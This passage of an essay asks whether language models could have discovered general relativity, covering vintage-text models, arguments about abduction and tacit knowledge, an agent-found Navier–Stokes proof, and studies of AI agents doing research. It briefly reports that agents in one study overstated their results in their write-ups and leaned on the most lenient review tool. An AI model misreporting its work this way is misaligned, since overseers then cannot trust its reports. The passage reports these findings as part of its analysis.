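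Much of this difference must come from the amount of text. TypewriterLM had 54 billion tokens and went through them about two and a half times in training. Even talkie's 260 billion is less than a hundredth of what DeepSeek used for its largest model. Many old pages also contain scanning errors, such as words split at the ends of lines, and Levine and colleagues suspect that these errors made talkie worse. They think they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as GPT-3.5. That would be a big improvement, but GPT-3.5's forecasts of a behavioural experiment were almost unrelated to the results.

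The training data is also limited by language. Einstein wrote his papers of the period in German, but talkie and TypewriterLM learned almost entirely from English, so they can't build on German debates they never read.

A success would also be hard to interpret, because modern text leaks into the training data. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several of his New Deal laws. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues traced two leaks in their own model, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way journals are catalogued. The recorded date can be the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can be mistaken for one from before 1913.

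Such leaks were rare in their tests. When asked about 1,025 events after its cutoff, the chat-tuned version of talkie showed some knowledge of fewer than 1% of them. But the questions covered famous events, not physics, and a single leaked chapter on relativity could be enough to make a model appear to discover the theory. Simple questions could also fail to reveal leaked facts in a base model. The base version of talkie correctly explained and dated only 2.9% of events from before its cutoff, compared with 34.5% for the tuned version.

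If a vintage model failed Hassabis's test today, the result would therefore show very little, because the model might be too small. A pass would be remarkable if the model's builders could rule out leaks, including through later tuning.

### The leap to new axioms

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that a language model would fail the test no matter how large it was. He takes his framework from a letter in which Einstein described discovery as a cycle. A scientist starts from experience, jumps to a set of axioms, deduces consequences from them and compares those with experience again. Zahavy thinks language models can't make the jump from experience to axioms.

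Zahavy distinguishes between deduction, induction and abduction, which a medical example can illustrate. A doctor who knows that measles causes a rash, and that a child has measles, can predict the rash by deduction. Someone who notices rashes in thousands of measles patients can infer the general rule by induction. A doctor who sees a rash and concludes that measles would best explain it is using abduction. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that models can choose among known causes in this way, but claims they can't invent a cause that nobody has described, as the first person to suggest an invisible germ had to.

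In his view, induction could not have produced general relativity because existing theory left almost no errors to correct. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that a body's resistance to acceleration matches its response to gravity, and Newton's theory predicted nearly everything. Mercury's orbit differed slightly from its predictions, but astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan. For a system trained to reduce its prediction errors, adding a planet would have been an easier fix than replacing Newton's theory.

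Zahavy rates models much higher on deduction. He thinks a model could notice that the constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time. He also thinks a model given Einstein's physical assumptions could plausibly derive the final equations and avoid one of Einstein's mistakes. In about 1913, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations but rejected them, wrongly believing that they didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein took two years to find the error.

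The assumptions themselves came from imagination. Einstein pictured a physicist in a closed box that accelerates steadily through empty space. Released objects seem to fall to the floor at the same rate, as they do on Earth, and Einstein concluded that acceleration and gravity are locally the same thing. *LLMs can't jump* attributes this step to a simulated bodily experience, which a system that has only read about falling can't have. Zahavy proposes giving AI systems interactive simulations of the physical world, where they could try things like cutting a lift's cable and observe the results. He limits the proposal to physical science and thinks mathematics would need a different kind of simulation.

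The history is persuasive, but it doesn't prove that language models can't make the jump to a new theory. The tiny errors in Newton's theory appear in measurements of planets, while a language model is trained on text. But physicists wrote at length about the conflict between Newton's gravity and the newer theories of light, so a model could read about the problem without discovering it in astronomical data.

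The missing bodily experience may also matter less than Zahavy thinks, since people have described falling, lifts and the motion of ships in great detail. Galileo had already argued that a passenger in a closed cabin can't tell whether the ship is at rest or moving steadily. Replacing steady motion with acceleration in his argument gives something quite close to Einstein's box. Einstein may well have needed to imagine the sensation, but that doesn't prove that everyone would need to in order to reach the idea.

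*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that base models extrapolate from their training data, guided by the prompt, and seem to reason well when the answer can clearly be extrapolated from that data. On this view, the dispute is about whether the equivalence of gravity and acceleration could have been extrapolated from the text available in 1906. *Mean Articulation Machines* warns against judging this by hindsight, because a breakthrough that people can describe in words afterwards may not have been derivable from earlier text.

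Even if a vintage model made ten thousand suggestions about gravity and one of them was that acceleration and gravity are equivalent, someone would still have to pick it out. The famous test of Einstein's theory, the bending of starlight by the Sun, came only in 1919. Zahavy may be right that text-only models would not have produced general relativity but wrong about where they would have failed, since they might have proposed the key idea without being able to pick it out.

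### What scientists say but don't write

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, attribute the problem to the training text. They argue that new scientific ideas first circulate in conversation within small groups of experts. Much of what those experts know is published late or never, so a model trained on writing learns of new ideas only after the most creative stage is over.

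One of their examples is an early gas laser. Many scientists who built it from the published circuit diagrams put a heavy capacitor on the bench, where it seemed to belong, and the laser didn't work. Groups in contact with a successful laboratory copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the laser. This kept a connecting wire short, which was essential, but some who copied the arrangement did not know why it worked. The explanation was not widely written down until later.

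The argument also applies to deciding what to ignore. Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent decades among gravitational wave physicists, once sent several of them a professional-looking paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. They chose not to study it. Some had never heard of the author or the journal, and the paper resembled other attacks on relativity that their field had stopped taking seriously. A model might learn to dismiss such papers from patterns in the literature. But Collins and Thorne point out that a purely statistical standard would also dismiss every radical idea that turned out to be right.

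One study tested models with a variation on the Monty Hall problem. In the original problem, a game show host hides a car in one of three boxes and goats in the other two. The contestant picks a box, and the host opens another that contains a goat. Switching to the remaining box then wins the car two times out of three. In the variation, the players are survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models tested in April 2025 recommended switching. All ten people whose answers the study counted raised the possibility that a survivor might prefer the goat, in which case it is better not to switch.

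The agreement among the models is striking, and the panel included outcome-trained models such as o3. But the comparison favoured the people. The researchers had just explained the original puzzle to the people, so the apocalypse was the only new detail, which made it an obvious hint. The researchers also excluded four replies, one of which was "yes", the same advice the models gave.

Collins and Thorne expect models to solve the puzzle within a year or two, once people have discussed it online or developers have corrected the answer by hand. This makes their view hard to test, because it can explain both failure and later success. They also report a case that doesn't fit their view well. Collins once told ChatGPT that the goats had defecated on their way into the boxes, which would give away where they were, and it handled the puzzle perfectly. Probably nobody had published that version,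 and Collins and Thorne admit they don't know how ChatGPT solved it.

Collins and Thorne's argument is strongest for experimental science, where it fits the lack of laboratory skill seen in the virus trials. It is weaker for theory, because theorists eventually write down most of their reasoning, and because the gap could shrink if scientists recorded more of their conversations. Collins and Thorne accept that models might learn from speech, but think the models would need something like an apprenticeship to learn which speakers are reliable.

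They make an exception for what they call hypernormal science, in which researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. They see no reason machines shouldn't contribute there. In 2026 the most dramatic results came from mathematics, where mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof.

### Ten thousand agents and a proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds even when a smooth outside force drives the fluid.

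This proof refutes the claim that language models can only repeat or summarise what people have written. Collins and Thorne wrote that models fail on new kinds of questions that people haven't discussed in writing. Mathematicians had discussed this question for decades, but the proof was not in the literature. If a Millennium Prize problem counts as a set puzzle, Collins and Thorne's exception for set puzzles covers much of difficult science.

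The result is much weaker evidence about pretraining, because OpenAI added outcome training and an enormous amount of search. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours add up to 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century for one agent working continuously. If each agent had worked alone with only a 1 in 5,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would have been about 86%, by the same arithmetic as for repeated sampling. Search on this scale can therefore make a very rare success likely, although the real agents may have shared partial results, which would make this calculation too simple.

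As with repeated sampling, a search of this size is useful only if something can pick out the right answer. A proof checker rejects any false step, so the agents could be wrong most of the time and still succeed. Einstein had no comparable way to check his ideas in 1907. The agents also kept working for more than three days.

OpenAI has not shown how well a base model would do with the same search and checker, so we can't tell how much pretraining contributed.

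People may also have contributed more than the headline suggests. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Live Science reports that OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the choice of method came partly from people, through the kind of unwritten exchange that Collins and Thorne describe.

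The result doesn't refute Zahavy's argument either. He had already accepted that models were becoming very good at deduction, and this problem came with its axioms and an exact statement of what to prove.

### Reinventing a training method

Machine learning research has fewer fixed rules than mathematics, but a computer can still score many of its results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) used this kind of scoring to run a modern version of Hassabis's test at the research group Epoch AI. They looked for a recent invention that models had not read about and asked agents to invent something equally good.

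The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The best agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models that already knew of SDPO did better but didn't fully solve the task.

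Those last two results suggest that a model can have read about a method and still fail to make it perform as well as its inventors did. The low scores of the other two are harder to attribute to a lack of knowledge, because both models had extensive knowledge of machine learning and the experiments showed whether an idea had worked.

But 15% doesn't mean that the agents were 15% as good as human researchers. The testers chose SDPO after it had succeeded, and most human teams given the same assignment would probably not have matched it either. The study also covers only one invention.

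Prime Intellect, an AI company, found something similar in 153 research runs by 18 models. In earlier experiments its agents had struggled to come up with new ideas, perhaps because they focused too much on other people's solutions online, so this time the company cut off their internet access. The strongest models chose and ran experiments much better than the rest, but no run produced a fundamentally new method, and everything that worked resembled something already in the literature.

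Agents can nevertheless beat people when the target is clear. Anthropic set nine agents a problem in which a strong model has to learn from a weaker one without copying its mistakes. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

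The agents in Anthropic's study had to beat existing methods, while Epoch's had to match an invention chosen because it worked well, which may explain much of the difference. In both studies, people chose the problem and decided how to score the results.

### Framing, checking and persistence

Another 2026 study, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, left more of those decisions to the agents. It gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, web access and a $3,000 budget. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, with scores of 1 and 2 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. These reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and two cases are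 a very small sample. The agents' logs are more informative than the scores because they show where the work went wrong.

Lack of persistence was one of the problems. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and hardly changed course afterwards. They spent less than half their budgets, although their instructions encouraged them to use the money, and one declared the project finished seven hours early.

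This may be the easiest weakness to fix. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the share of its research tasks that agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If an agent had the same risk of failure in every hour, doubling the length of a task would square its chance of success, and 46% would become 21%. The actual rate of 35% suggests that something other than a steady build-up of mistakes determines which tasks fail. The type of work matters, since agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring a training run but only 25% of tasks writing the code that serves models to users.

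The agents also handled checking poorly. They reviewed their drafts with several automated tools, which identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient tool. Caveats can't get a false step past a proof checker. BootLoops avoided this difficulty by looking for problems whose answers can be checked exactly, but such problems are rare in research on a new drug or an economic theory.

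The agents also had trouble deciding exactly what to investigate and what would count as an answer. They knew enough to propose some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but they abandoned these after trying them on poor or artificial data. They lacked the judgement to see that these directions deserved a better test.

More pretraining probably helps least with choosing which question to ask. A program can keep a model working, and in some fields another program can check its answers, but there is no automatic way to score whether it asked the right question. Einstein's contemporaries treated the equality of inertial and gravitational mass as a well-measured fact that needed no explanation. A model that predicts their writing well will tend to treat it the same way, unless somebody asks it why the two should be equal.
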